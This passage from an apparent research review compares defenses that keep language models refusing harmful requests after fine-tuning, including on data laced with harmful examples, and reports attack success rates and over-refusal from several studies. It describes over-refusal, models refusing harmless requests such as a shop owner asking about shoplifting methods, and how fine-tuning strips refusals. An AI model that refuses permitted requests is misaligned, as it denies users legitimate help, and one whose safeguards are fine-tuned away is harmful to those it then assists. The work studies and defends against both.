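EWC failed in opposite ways on two tasks. On mathematics it barely affected accuracy but left the ASR at 44.8%, as one would expect from a weak penalty. On code it cut the ASR to 8.7%, but the model solved 14 of the HumanEval problems instead of 34, which suggests the penalty was far too strong. The researchers may have used one penalty strength for all tasks, as they did for the learning rate and other training settings, which would explain both results. EWC might do better if the penalty were tuned for each task, but a provider would have to repeat the tuning for each customer.

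Huang and colleagues had even worse results with EWC. Their model's accuracy on the same sentiment task fell to 18%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. They describe the penalty as the plain squared distance from the aligned weights, without the Fisher values that are meant to let unimportant weights move. Neither study shows how well a well-tuned EWC performs.

This comparison omits SafeInstr and Safe LoRA and includes Lisa only for mathematics, where it had an ASR of 0% and an accuracy of 19.6%. The study therefore does not compare mixing with parameter protection for honest users with harmless data, the most common case. DER and A-GEM succeeded, which shows that 250 safety examples contain enough information to preserve refusal, but it does not show that adding them to the training data would have been enough.

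### One harmful example in ten

The next table gives results on the same three tasks with a harmful fraction of 0.1. Alssum and colleagues added mixing and Safe LoRA to this comparison and dropped EWC.

| Method | Math: ASR | Math: accuracy | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 78.3% | 94.5% | 86.9% | 20.1% |
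| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 21.4% | 6.4% | 94.7% | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 35.5% | 18.3% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 20.0% | 6.6% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 94.6% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| DER | 2.3% | 20.8% | 5.9% | 94.3% | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.3% |

Mixing 250 safety examples with 500 harmful ones cut the ASR from an average of about 81% to 6.5% and lowered accuracy by at most one point. As in the original Safe LoRA experiments, the model was much safer than it would have been if it had fit the data perfectly.

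Safe LoRA did much worse than mixing on all three tasks, and on sentiment it hardly changed the ASR. This is the opposite of what the theory suggests for harmful data, but it may not reflect Safe LoRA at its best. Its accuracy on mathematics and sentiment was slightly above that of plain fine-tuning, so its similarity threshold probably left most of the update in place. A stricter threshold would probably have lowered the ASR, but it would also have removed more of what the model learned about the task.

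A-GEM was one of the safest methods on harmless data but one of the weakest on data with harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the refusals. A-GEM's design adds to the problem because each check uses a small random batch of safety examples, which can miss a harmful step, and no loss term later restores the lost refusals. Mixing and DER can recover because they train on the refusals themselves.

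The researchers then raised the harmful fraction on mathematics for three of the methods, keeping the total at 5,000 examples.

| Harmful fraction | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 76.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| 0.3 | 84.8% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

DER and Lisa degrade slowly. DER is more accurate at the highest fraction, 20.6% compared with 18.6%, though the gap is within the noise of a 500-problem test. SafeInstr is missing again, so the results do not show how much harmful data 250 mixed-in examples can counteract.

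LwF collapses when the share of harmful examples rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Alssum and colleagues suggest that imitation becomes hard to optimise when the training data differ greatly from what the aligned model learned on. That could explain a decline, but it doesn't easily explain a jump from 2.7% to 55.6%. Each harmful example adds both a push towards compliance and a penalty for departing from the aligned model's internal states, so doubling the number of harmful examples should strengthen both.

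The jump could also come from a mistake in the tables. On mathematics and sentiment, LwF's ASR and accuracy at a harmful fraction of 0.1 are identical to the last digit to its results on harmless data. On code, the ASR is also identical, and the accuracy differs by one HumanEval problem. Every other method that appears in both tables became less safe when harmful examples replaced task examples. Separate runs on different data are very unlikely to match this closely. If the figures at 0.1 come from the harmless runs, LwF may already fail at 0.1, and the apparent threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 would disappear. LwF's good results with harmful data need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

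Results on other models are less complete. The researchers carried three methods forward. On mathematics, presumably with the same harmful fraction of 0.1, these methods compare as follows.

| Method | Mistral-7B: ASR | Gemma-2B: ASR | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Gemma-2B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 30.4% |
| Lisa | 19.5% | 0.6% | 48.4% | 21.0% |
| DER | 7.1% | 4.0% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
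| LwF | 12.5% | 11.1% | 36.6% | 28.2% |

Lisa's behaviour depends heavily on the model. With Lisa, Mistral still answered almost a fifth of harmful requests, while Gemma was safer than with any other method but lost nine points of accuracy. The strength of Lisa's pull suits some models better than others. DER was more consistent, which is the best evidence in the study for preferring it to Lisa.

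### Over-refusal and smaller safety sets

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest and two parts of OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The figures below are averages over these three test sets for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning with a harmful fraction of 0.1.

| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
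| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Plain fine-tuning rarely refuses harmless requests only because it rarely refuses anything. Lisa and DER have low ASR but refuse up to a quarter of harmless requests. LwF seems to avoid this trade-off, but its safety figures in the same table are suspicious.

The table omits the aligned model's refusal rate before fine-tuning. If that model already refused 15% of these requests, DER preserved its behaviour almost exactly, as its loss is designed to do, but if it refused 3%, DER made it much more cautious. The table also omits SafeInstr and Safe LoRA. SafeInstr is the more important omission because over-refusal is the best-known side effect of mixing in safety data. A provider choosing between mixing and DER cannot tell from this study which would refuse more legitimate requests.

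Fewer safety examples might reduce over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues tested smaller numbers, again on mathematics with a harmful fraction of 0.1, but did not report over-refusal at those sizes. With 50, 150 and 250 examples, DER's ASR was 3.5%, 2.4% and 2.3%, and Lisa's was 3.1%, 1.6% and 1.8%. Accuracy changed by about a point, with no clear trend. Fifty safety examples against 500 harmful ones therefore worked nearly as well as 250. The researchers did not run this test on SafeInstr, and fifty examples may be too few for mixing, which trains on each one only three times.

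### Do hybrids beat mixing the same examples?

At a harmful fraction of 0.1, Lisa's ASR was four points lower than SafeInstr's on mathematics and six points lower on code, but Lisa was no safer on sentiment. Its accuracy was 1.4 points lower on mathematics and 2.4 points lower on code. DER lowered the ASR relative to SafeInstr by 3.5 points on mathematics, 0.5 on sentiment and 5.5 on code, with nearly the same accuracy. A-GEM was less safe than SafeInstr on mathematics and sentiment and about equal on code. Methods that use safety examples and also constrain the update do not reliably improve on simply training on those examples.

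Lisa and DER lead in the tables, but their leads are small compared with the 70 to 80 points that separate mixing from plain fine-tuning. The tables give one figure per condition, with no spread across random seeds, and Heimann and Jacob's repeated runs varied by as much as some of these gaps. The description of the training settings also mentions no search over each method's own settings, such as Lisa's ρ, DER's α or the number of examples for SafeInstr. A second mixing run with 500 examples might have closed the gap to DER while increasing over-refusal.

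The methods also use the same 250 examples different numbers of times. Under mixing, the model sees each safety example three times in three passes over the data. In their original forms, A-GEM and DER draw a batch of stored examples at every training step. With a batch of five and 3,000 steps, the model would see each example 60 times on average, and each step would take about twice the computation. Lisa's usual split, with a tenth of all steps on safety data, would show each example six times. If Alssum and colleagues kept those procedures, part of DER's advantage may come from training more on refusals. Repeating the safety examples in the mixture would test this.

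Huang and colleagues also compared Lisa with mixing in their own experiments. They aligned a Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it with five fractions of harmful data from 0 to 0.3. The table gives averages for the sentiment task. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to about 34% of harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
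| Mixing | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the pull | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| The pull without safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa | 39.6% | 94.8% |

Alternating between safety data and user data was worse than mixing them. Lisa's advantage comes from its pull toward a reference point, which on its own kept the model as safe as it had been before fine-tuning but lowered accuracy by eight points. Adding the safety phases lets the reference point move, so the model learns the task better but loses some of its safety. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the pull adds only about 8% to the time per training step and about 3 gigabytes of memory.

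The mixing arm in this experiment was weak. It used 1,000 safety examples, compared with 10,000 for Lisa. Huang and colleagues chose the smaller number to equalize computation, but it also gave mixing less variety. Both methods used BeaverTails answers labeled "safe", the kind of data that backfired in the tests by Fang and colleagues. On mathematics, the 1,000 examples lowered Llama-2's rate of harmful answers only from 52.3% to 48.9%. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a quarter as many examples lowered it from 76.7% to 5.8%. The two studies used different judges and test questions, but the quality of the refusals is the most plausible reason for the large difference. Lisa depends less on that quality because its pull works whatever the safety data contain. That could make it useful to a provider with poor safety data, though cleaning the data would probably help more.

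*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, casts doubt on how well Lisa transfers between models. The researchers built a library of defenses and ran them on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned on harmless data. Lisa, AsFT, SPPFT and four other training-time methods barely improved on plain fine-tuning, and none transferred from one model family to another. In the transfer tests, their average refusal rate across seven benchmarks was 22% or less. These are single runs, and settings tuned for one model may explain the failures, since Lisa's results in *Unforgotten Safety* also varied greatly between Mistral and Gemma. Seth and colleagues do not list mixing among their methods, so the library cannot yet show whether it transfers better.

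The cleanest test is to hold the safety examples and training steps constant and change only the loss. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared supervised refusals with logit matching this way, using the same 500 examples and three random seeds for one task order. However, their models learned three tasks in a row rather than one.

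## Three tasks in a row, with the number of training steps matched

A company may fine-tune the same model several times, first on its code, then on its documents, then on its customers' questions. Each round starts from the previous round's weights, so small losses of refusal can add up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in a row, which are generating code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task has 5,000 harmless examples, and they train on these for three passes with rank-16 LoRA. After each task, they merge the adapter into the weights and train a new one for the next task.

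At the start, Mistral gives harmful answers to 52.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection covering crimes such as hacking and harassment. Llama does so for 5.8%. But Llama refuses 72.4% of the hardest harmless prompts, compared with 13.0% for Mistral. A defense that preserved both models' starting behavior would therefore leave Mistral too compliant and Llama too cautious.

The hard harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal tests that Alssum and colleagues used. To build it, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound dangerous. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The hard subset keeps about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused anyway. In a typical borderline request, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look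 out for.

Some of these prompts may deserve a refusal, so the ideal refusal rate on the hard subset is probably above zero. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That would be up to about 1,400 of the full 80,000, more than the hard subset contains, and leading models are especially likely to refuse them. XSTest has fewer mislabeled prompts but is easier, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report results on both.

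### How much safety is lost without a defense

The researchers ran plain fine-tuning in all six possible orders. The table gives the ASR after the third task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
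| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

Every order made both models less safe, and the last task mattered most. Science questions raised Llama's ASR only to 10.4% when they came first, but the two orders that ended with science averaged 47.7%. Safety did not always decline steadily. In the last row, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% after the second task to 57.9% after the third. Safety also declined when the tasks were all of one kind. Three successive batches of code, with a third as much data in total, raised ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

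Task order mattered much less in the SafeAnchor experiments on medicine, law and code. Guo and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning lowered the safety score from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Refusal is only one part of that score, so differences in refusal may not show up in it. Their tasks were also different, and none was in a second language.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran their full comparison of defenses on three of the six orders: the first, second and last in the table. These are the two orders that damaged Llama most and the one that damaged it least. Plain fine-tuning averages 38.3% on Llama over these three orders and 33.5% over all six, so the damage in the full comparison is slightly worse than a random order would cause on average.

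### Four conditions and a matched control

For each task, the researchers add the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples and shuffle them together. Of the 500, 350 are harmful requests with refusals and 150 are harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss has two switches, α and β:

L_task + β · L_safe + α · (average squared difference between the model's logits and the starting model's)

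L_safe is the ordinary loss on the supplied answers, and the last term is the logit matching that DER uses.

| Condition | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing (supervised replay) | 1 | 0 |
| Logit matching | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

All three defenses therefore use the same examples the same number of times. The comparison by Alssum and colleagues could not guarantee this.

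The extra examples also lengthen training. With 16 examples per update, three passes through 5,000 examples take 936 updates, and three passes through 5,500 take 1,032. The 96 additional updates, or the different way of forming batches, could account for some of the defenses' effect. To check this, the researchers ran a fifth condition, Matched Plain, which puts the safety examples in the batches but gives them no weight in the loss. The model makes 1,032 updates and learns only from the task.

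This control gave harmful answers slightly more often than plain fine-tuning, at 71.2% compared with 69.6% on Mistral and 41.7% compared with 38.3% on Llama. The largest differences, calculated from unrounded figures, were 3.3 points in ASR and 2.9 points in over-refusal. Mixing lowered the ASR by 69 points on Mistral and 37 on Llama, so the extra updates cannot explain its effect. The researchers ran the control with a single random seed and do not treat it as equivalent to plain fine-tuning, but any plausible error is far smaller than the reductions from mixing.

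The mixing condition gives the safety data several times more weight than an ordinary mixture of the same size would. In an ordinary mixture of 500 safety and 5,000 task examples, the safety loss has a weight of 0.1 relative to the task loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead average the two losses separately within each batch and then add them. About 78% of batches of 16 contain at least one safety example, and in those batches a single refusal can count as much as all the task examples together. The average weight of the safety loss is therefore about 0.78, or about 0.3 if the program splits each batch into groups of four, as it did for a third model. The results below probably overstate both the safety and the over-refusal that a provider would get from simply adding 500 examples.

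### Harmful answers and over-refusal together

The next table gives averages over the three orders.

| Model | Condition | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Mixing | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Logit matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
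| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Mixing | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Logit matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, mixing nearly eliminated harmful answers but raised the share of hard harmless prompts the model refused from about one in eight to two in three. Logit matching had much smaller effects. It undid the damage from fine-tuning, leaving ASR about five points below the starting model's and over-refusal about five points above. That is a good result only for a provider who was satisfied with the starting model, which answered half of all harmful requests.

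This difference is expected from the two losses. Mixing keeps training the model to refuse after logit matching would have stopped, and the model also starts refusing requests unlike those in the safety data. When the two terms are combined, the logit penalty counteracts this, and over-refusal falls between the levels of the two methods alone. On XSTest, the combination reduced over-refusal relative to mixing by about 11 points on Mistral and 14 on Llama. It raised ASR by six points on Mistral and by almost nothing on Llama.

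These results differ from those for single-task fine-tuning, where DER was somewhat safer than mixing on a freshly aligned model. DER copies the original model's logits, so it preserves Llama-3's safety, with an ASR of 4.9%, but also Mistral's compliance with harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues left open whether over-refusal after logit matching is new or inherited. On Llama-3 it is almost entirely inherited, at 4.5% on XSTest, compared with 4.8% before fine-tuning, and 74.9% on the hard prompts, compared with 72.4%.

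Mixing helped Mistral tell harmful requests from harmless ones in easy cases, but on hard prompts it mostly reduced harmful answers at the expense of refusing more harmless requests. A rough gauge, like the one Heimann and Jacob used, is the share of harmful requests that get no harmful answer minus the share of harmless ones that the model refuses. Measured against XSTest, this gap widened from 43 points before fine-tuning to 71 after mixing. Measured against the hard prompts, it went from 35 points to 33. Cui and colleagues saw the same trade-off across 32 models, where the rates of refusing harmful and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89.

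On Llama, plain fine-tuning cut refusals of hard harmless prompts from 72.4% to 11.1%, a side effect some users would welcome, but all three defenses brought the refusals back. None of the three achieved both fewer harmful answers than the fine-tuned model and fewer needless refusals than the original.

Accuracy on the three tasks hardly differed between conditions. Mistral's average final score for code similarity was between 53.2 and 54.1 in every condition, up from 9.8 before fine-tuning. By the end of the sequence, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by at most 1.2 points with a defense and up to 2.3 points without one. A provider who checked only task scores and harmful answers would see no downside to mixing.

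Several checks support the main pattern. When science was the last task, Mistral's ASR over three random seeds was 1.1% with mixing and 45.4% with logit matching, with a spread of one or two points. On three other sets of harmful requests, mixing kept ASR at 2.5% or less for both models. Gemma-2-9B, tested in one task order, also became more cautious with mixing. It refused 91.6% of the hard prompts, compared with 79.0% originally and 82.4% with logit matching. Its ASR started at 2.1%, so any defense had little room to improve it.

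All of these tests use direct harmful requests. Guo and colleagues also attacked their sequentially trained Llama-2 with text strings automatically optimised to make a model comply. The model trained with mixing refused 49% of these attacks, compared with 31% after plain fine-tuning, so mixing may protect much less against a determined attacker than the 1.0% figure implies.

### What was in the safety data

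The researchers filtered the 500 examples using the starting model, keeping harmful requests only if it already refused them and harmless requests only if it already answered them. Examples that Mistral already handled were enough to lower its ASR from 52% to 1%, at least with this much weight on the safety loss, although Zhang and colleagues found that requests a model fails on are better training material.

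Because of the same filter, no example in the mixture shows the model answering a harmless request that it used to refuse, so the data does not directly correct Llama's over-refusal.

The harmless examples are also worded differently from the test prompts. The harmful requests are plainly worded, while the harmless ones are elaborate, like jailbreak attempts. A model can get all 500 right by learning to refuse short, alarming questions and answer long, contrived ones. XSTest and the hard OR-Bench prompts consist of short, alarming questions that a model should answer. Adding plainly worded harmless requests might reduce over-refusal more than the existing 150 examples do, though nobody has tested this in the three-task setup.

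Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared the usual 350 harmful and 150 harmless examples with 250 of each, on two task orders with Mistral. The 350/150 split comes from the combined condition, so the test appears to apply to mixing with logit matching rather than to mixing alone.

| Order | Safety examples (harmful/harmless) | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
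| Science, summaries, code | 350/150 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 250/250 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 350/150 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 250/250 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

An equal balance lowered refusals of the hard prompts by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by one to six points. The model still refused almost four times as many hard prompts as it had originally, and its XSTest results barely changed. The study kept the total at 500 and did not vary the weights α and β. Using fewer safety examples or a smaller β would be the obvious way to look for a better compromise, because the ASR of 1.0% leaves a lot of room to give up some safety.

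It is also unclear when the over-refusal appears, because the researchers measured it only before the first task and after the last. The same 500 examples are reused for every task, so by the end the model has trained on each one nine times. Over-refusal could grow with each round or appear in full after the first. If it grows with each round, a provider could use fewer examples in later rounds.

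### Safe LoRA on the same runs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA to the adapters from their plain fine-tuning runs, projecting the matrices whose similarity fell below the released threshold of τ = 0.5. On Llama, the method cut ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised refusals of hard harmless prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, it did not help, with an ASR of 72.4% compared with 69.6% for plain fine-tuning.

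The researchers present Llama's rise in over-refusal as a drawback of the projection, but it may also be a partial return to the starting model's behavior. The projection reversed 55% of the increase in ASR caused by fine-tuning and restored 53% of the original over-refusal. Scaling down the whole update might have had a similar effect. If Safe LoRA had removed only the harmful part of the update, ASR should have recovered more fully than over-refusal did.

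This still gives Llama the middle position that the three replay conditions could not. Whether that position is better depends on how bad a harmful answer is relative to a needless refusal. With mixing, the model gave harmful answers to 19 fewer requests per 100 than with Safe LoRA, but it refused about 34 more hard harmless prompts per 100.

The Mistral result depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate rerun on one order, the researchers tried four values:

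| Threshold τ | Harmful answers out of 240 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 121 | 50.4% |
| Mistral before fine-tuning | 125 | 52.1% |

At τ = 1.0 the method projects every matrix, and ASR returns to roughly the starting level. The lower thresholds changed ASR by no more than chance could produce. The sweep has no value between 0.5 and 1.0, where a compromise would have to lie. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores under Safe LoRA at any threshold. Because heavy projection reduced task performance in the original *Safe LoRA* experiments, the model at τ = 1.0 may have lost much of what it learned.

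A shared threshold is a poor test of the method because the right setting differs between models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried projecting only the ten matrices with the lowest similarity. That is about 8% of the 128 in their adapters, well below the 35% that the method's developers recommend for Llama-3. Projecting these ten left ASR at 36.5% on Llama and 74.7% on Mistral.

An independent experiment shows that Safe LoRA's default threshold, τ = 0.5, can work on one model and fail on another. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, fine-tuned two small models on instruction-following data of which 5% was harmful, then applied Safe LoRA at that threshold. On Gemma-3-4B, ASR fell from 48.85% to 4.04% and the model followed instructions as well as before. On Llama-3.2-3B, ASR was 62.12%, slightly worse than the 60.58% without a defense. At τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA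 projected very few matrices and made almost no difference. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, but that cannot explain such a wide gap between the two models.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA differently from normal use. They finished all three rounds of plain fine-tuning before projecting the saved adapters, whereas a provider would project after each round and train the next on the result. Their second adapter was therefore trained on top of an unprojected first adapter but then had to work on top of a projected one. This difference could have helped or hurt Safe LoRA.

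### A second sequence with both arms

Guo and colleagues used the more natural procedure of projecting after every task. Their SafeAnchor experiments also test mixing, with BeaverTails examples making up 10% of each task's data. The table gives their results after the medicine, law and code tasks, averaged over five random seeds. The safety score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: safety | Llama-2-7B: tasks | Mistral-7B: safety | Mistral-7B: tasks |
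|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Mixing | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |

On both models, mixing beat Safe LoRA by about 3.5 points on safety and about three points on task performance. The spread between seeds was 1.5 to 1.8 points for safety and less than one point for the tasks. This is modest but consistent evidence for mixing, and it includes measured task scores, which the other study lacks for Safe LoRA.

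Guo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that mixing is not enough, since it recovered less than half of the lost safety on Llama-2. Their test may make mixing look weaker than it is, for two reasons. The safety data came from BeaverTails, which made several models more harmful in experiments by Fang and colleagues. Two thirds of the safety score also measures truthfulness and bias, which refusals do not train. However, Guo and colleagues report no results for over-refusal, so the comparison leaves out mixing's main drawback.

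A longer sequence of five tasks on Llama-2 partly supports the theoretical prediction that mixing helps more as tasks accumulate. Mixing's lead over plain fine-tuning grew from 4 points after the first task to 12, 21, 25 and 26 after the fifth. But even with fresh refusals mixed in every round, the model still lost about eight points per task and ended at 50.9.

### Why the refusal direction did not predict the safest model

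Several recent defenses try to keep a model's internal representation of refusal in place. They begin by computing the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a vector called the refusal direction:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Increasing a model's activations along this direction tends to make it refuse, and removing them tends to make it comply. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after fine-tuning measures how far the direction has turned. For example, if the difference is (2, 0) before fine-tuning and (2, 1) after, the cosine is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

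Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that the refusal direction turns steadily during fine-tuning, most sharply in the first epoch. They added a penalty that keeps the activations' projections onto the original direction near their starting values, which reduced the loss of safety. They concluded that the drift is one of the main causes of that loss. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful requests activated the refusal-related directions less strongly, and ASR rose as this activation weakened. They similarly argue that the loss of safety is a geometric failure rather than simple forgetting.

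But in both experiments, the fine-tuning that moved the direction also made the model less safe, so the two changes were bound to occur together. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included a condition that moved the direction while making the model safer. They computed the direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts at one layer of each model. They then deleted the direction from the activations and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 other harmful prompts.

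| Model | Condition | Cosine with original direction | ASR | Refusals lost when the direction is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| | Mixing | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| | Logit matching | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| | Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
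| | Plain fine-tuning | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| | Mixing | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| | Logit matching | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| | Both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

On Mistral, plain fine-tuning produced the most harmful model in the table and mixing produced the safest, although both rotated the direction by nearly the same amount. Logit matching and the combined condition left the direction almost unchanged, but their ASRs differ by 40 points.

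The cosine measures how closely the model resembles its starting point, not its safety. If the starting model answers half of all harmful requests, the fine-tuned model could preserve the direction perfectly and still answer half of them. The cosine also doesn't show whether a change makes refusal more or less likely. The direction captures only the average difference between harmful and harmless requests at one layer. The threshold for refusal also depends on later layers, which can change while the direction stays the same.

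None of this refutes Du and colleagues. On Llama, which began safe, the conditions that preserved the direction also kept ASR low. Penalizing drift is a reasonable way to protect a model that is already as safe as the provider wants, but there is no reason to expect it to improve a model like Mistral. Providers should not use the cosine to choose between defenses.

The deletion test raises a further problem for methods that protect a direction found before training. In the original Llama, deleting the direction removed 69% of refusals. After mixing, deleting the model's own updated direction removed only 6%, in all three random seeds. The retrained model still refused, but it no longer relied on the direction that the standard procedure finds. Its refusals may now depend on another direction or another layer, but a test of one layer and 60 prompts cannot show which. The negative figure for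 Mistral means that refusals rose after the deletion, but that model had refused only about nine of the 60 prompts, so the change amounts to two or three answers.

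## Papers that propose a new defense: who runs the mixing baseline, and how well

Most papers in this field propose a new defense. If they test mixing at all, they use it as a baseline, often with one set of examples and no tuning.

Of seven defenses from 2025 and 2026, only three protect weights. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to the weights after fine-tuning. CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, shrinks parts of a finished LoRA update. WSR-Tune, the rotation method from Kim and colleagues, freezes weights during training.

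The other four defenses don't work by protecting weights, so a win for any of them is not evidence that protecting weights works. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which holds steady the probabilities of about 50 tokens that are common in refusals. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient of the user's task when it conflicts with a safety gradient. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents Buffer-and-Reinforce, which works through extra LoRA adapters. RefusalGuard (Asif and Amiri) keeps refusal-related activations in place.

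| Method | What it constrains | Mixing arm | Safety examples in that arm | Mixing tuned? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | Output probabilities | Yes, in an appendix | 500 from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 4,500 task and 500 harmful examples | No, one size | PACT far safer, mixing 3 points more accurate |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Training, through extra adapters | Yes | 100 per 1,000 user examples | No, though six other baselines were | Equal safety on harmless data, Buffer-and-Reinforce much safer on harmful data |
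| SafeGrad | Gradients and outputs | Yes | 100 from an extended BeaverTails, per 1,000 user examples | No, one size | Equal at 5% harmful data, SafeGrad much safer at 25% |
| LSSF | Weights, after training | Yes, under the name VLGuard | 500 from the Bianchi dataset, with 50,000 task and 500 harmful examples | No, one size | LSSF far safer on two of three tests |
| WSR-Tune | Weights, during training | Yes | Refusals, probably from the Circuit Breakers dataset | Learning rate, at least | WSR-Tune safer on six models, by 0.6 to 6.7 points |
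| CSULoRA | LoRA weights, after training | No | None | Not applicable | Safer than plain LoRA and five other defenses |
| RefusalGuard | Activations | Apparently not | None | Not applicable | No comparison with mixing |

### PACT against 500 examples labeled safe

PACT first finds the tokens that distinguish an aligned model from its unaligned base. The aligned model answers a set of harmful requests. At each position in the answers, PACT subtracts the base model's probability for each token from the aligned model's, then averages the differences. The 50 tokens with the highest averages become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant".

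Wang and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by changing their scores as Qwen2.5-7B generated its responses. Raising the scores cut ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, and banning the tokens raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens changed ASR by at most 1.5 points. The test used only harmful requests, so it does not measure how often a model with a strong preference for "cannot" would refuse harmless ones.

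During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the task loss:

L_task + 3 · KL(aligned model ‖ current model)

PACT computes the penalty over the safety tokens only, at every position of the answers in the user's own data, so training needs no safety examples. On harmful examples, the aligned model's predictions are a poor reference, because after a harmful request and the start of a compliant answer it tends to predict more compliance. PACT therefore blends in a second set of predictions, which the aligned model makes from the answer so far, without the request.

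This second reference accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Wang and colleagues added PACT's components one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using news classification data with a harmful fraction of 0.1. ASR on HarmBench was 73.0% with a penalty over the whole vocabulary and 69.0% when they restricted the penalty to the safety tokens. Weighting the tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the second reference lowered it to 10.5%. The last component, fading out the second reference later in the answer, raised it slightly to 13.5%. Hiding the request from the reference model might work nearly as well with the full vocabulary, although the paper's title credits a few tokens.

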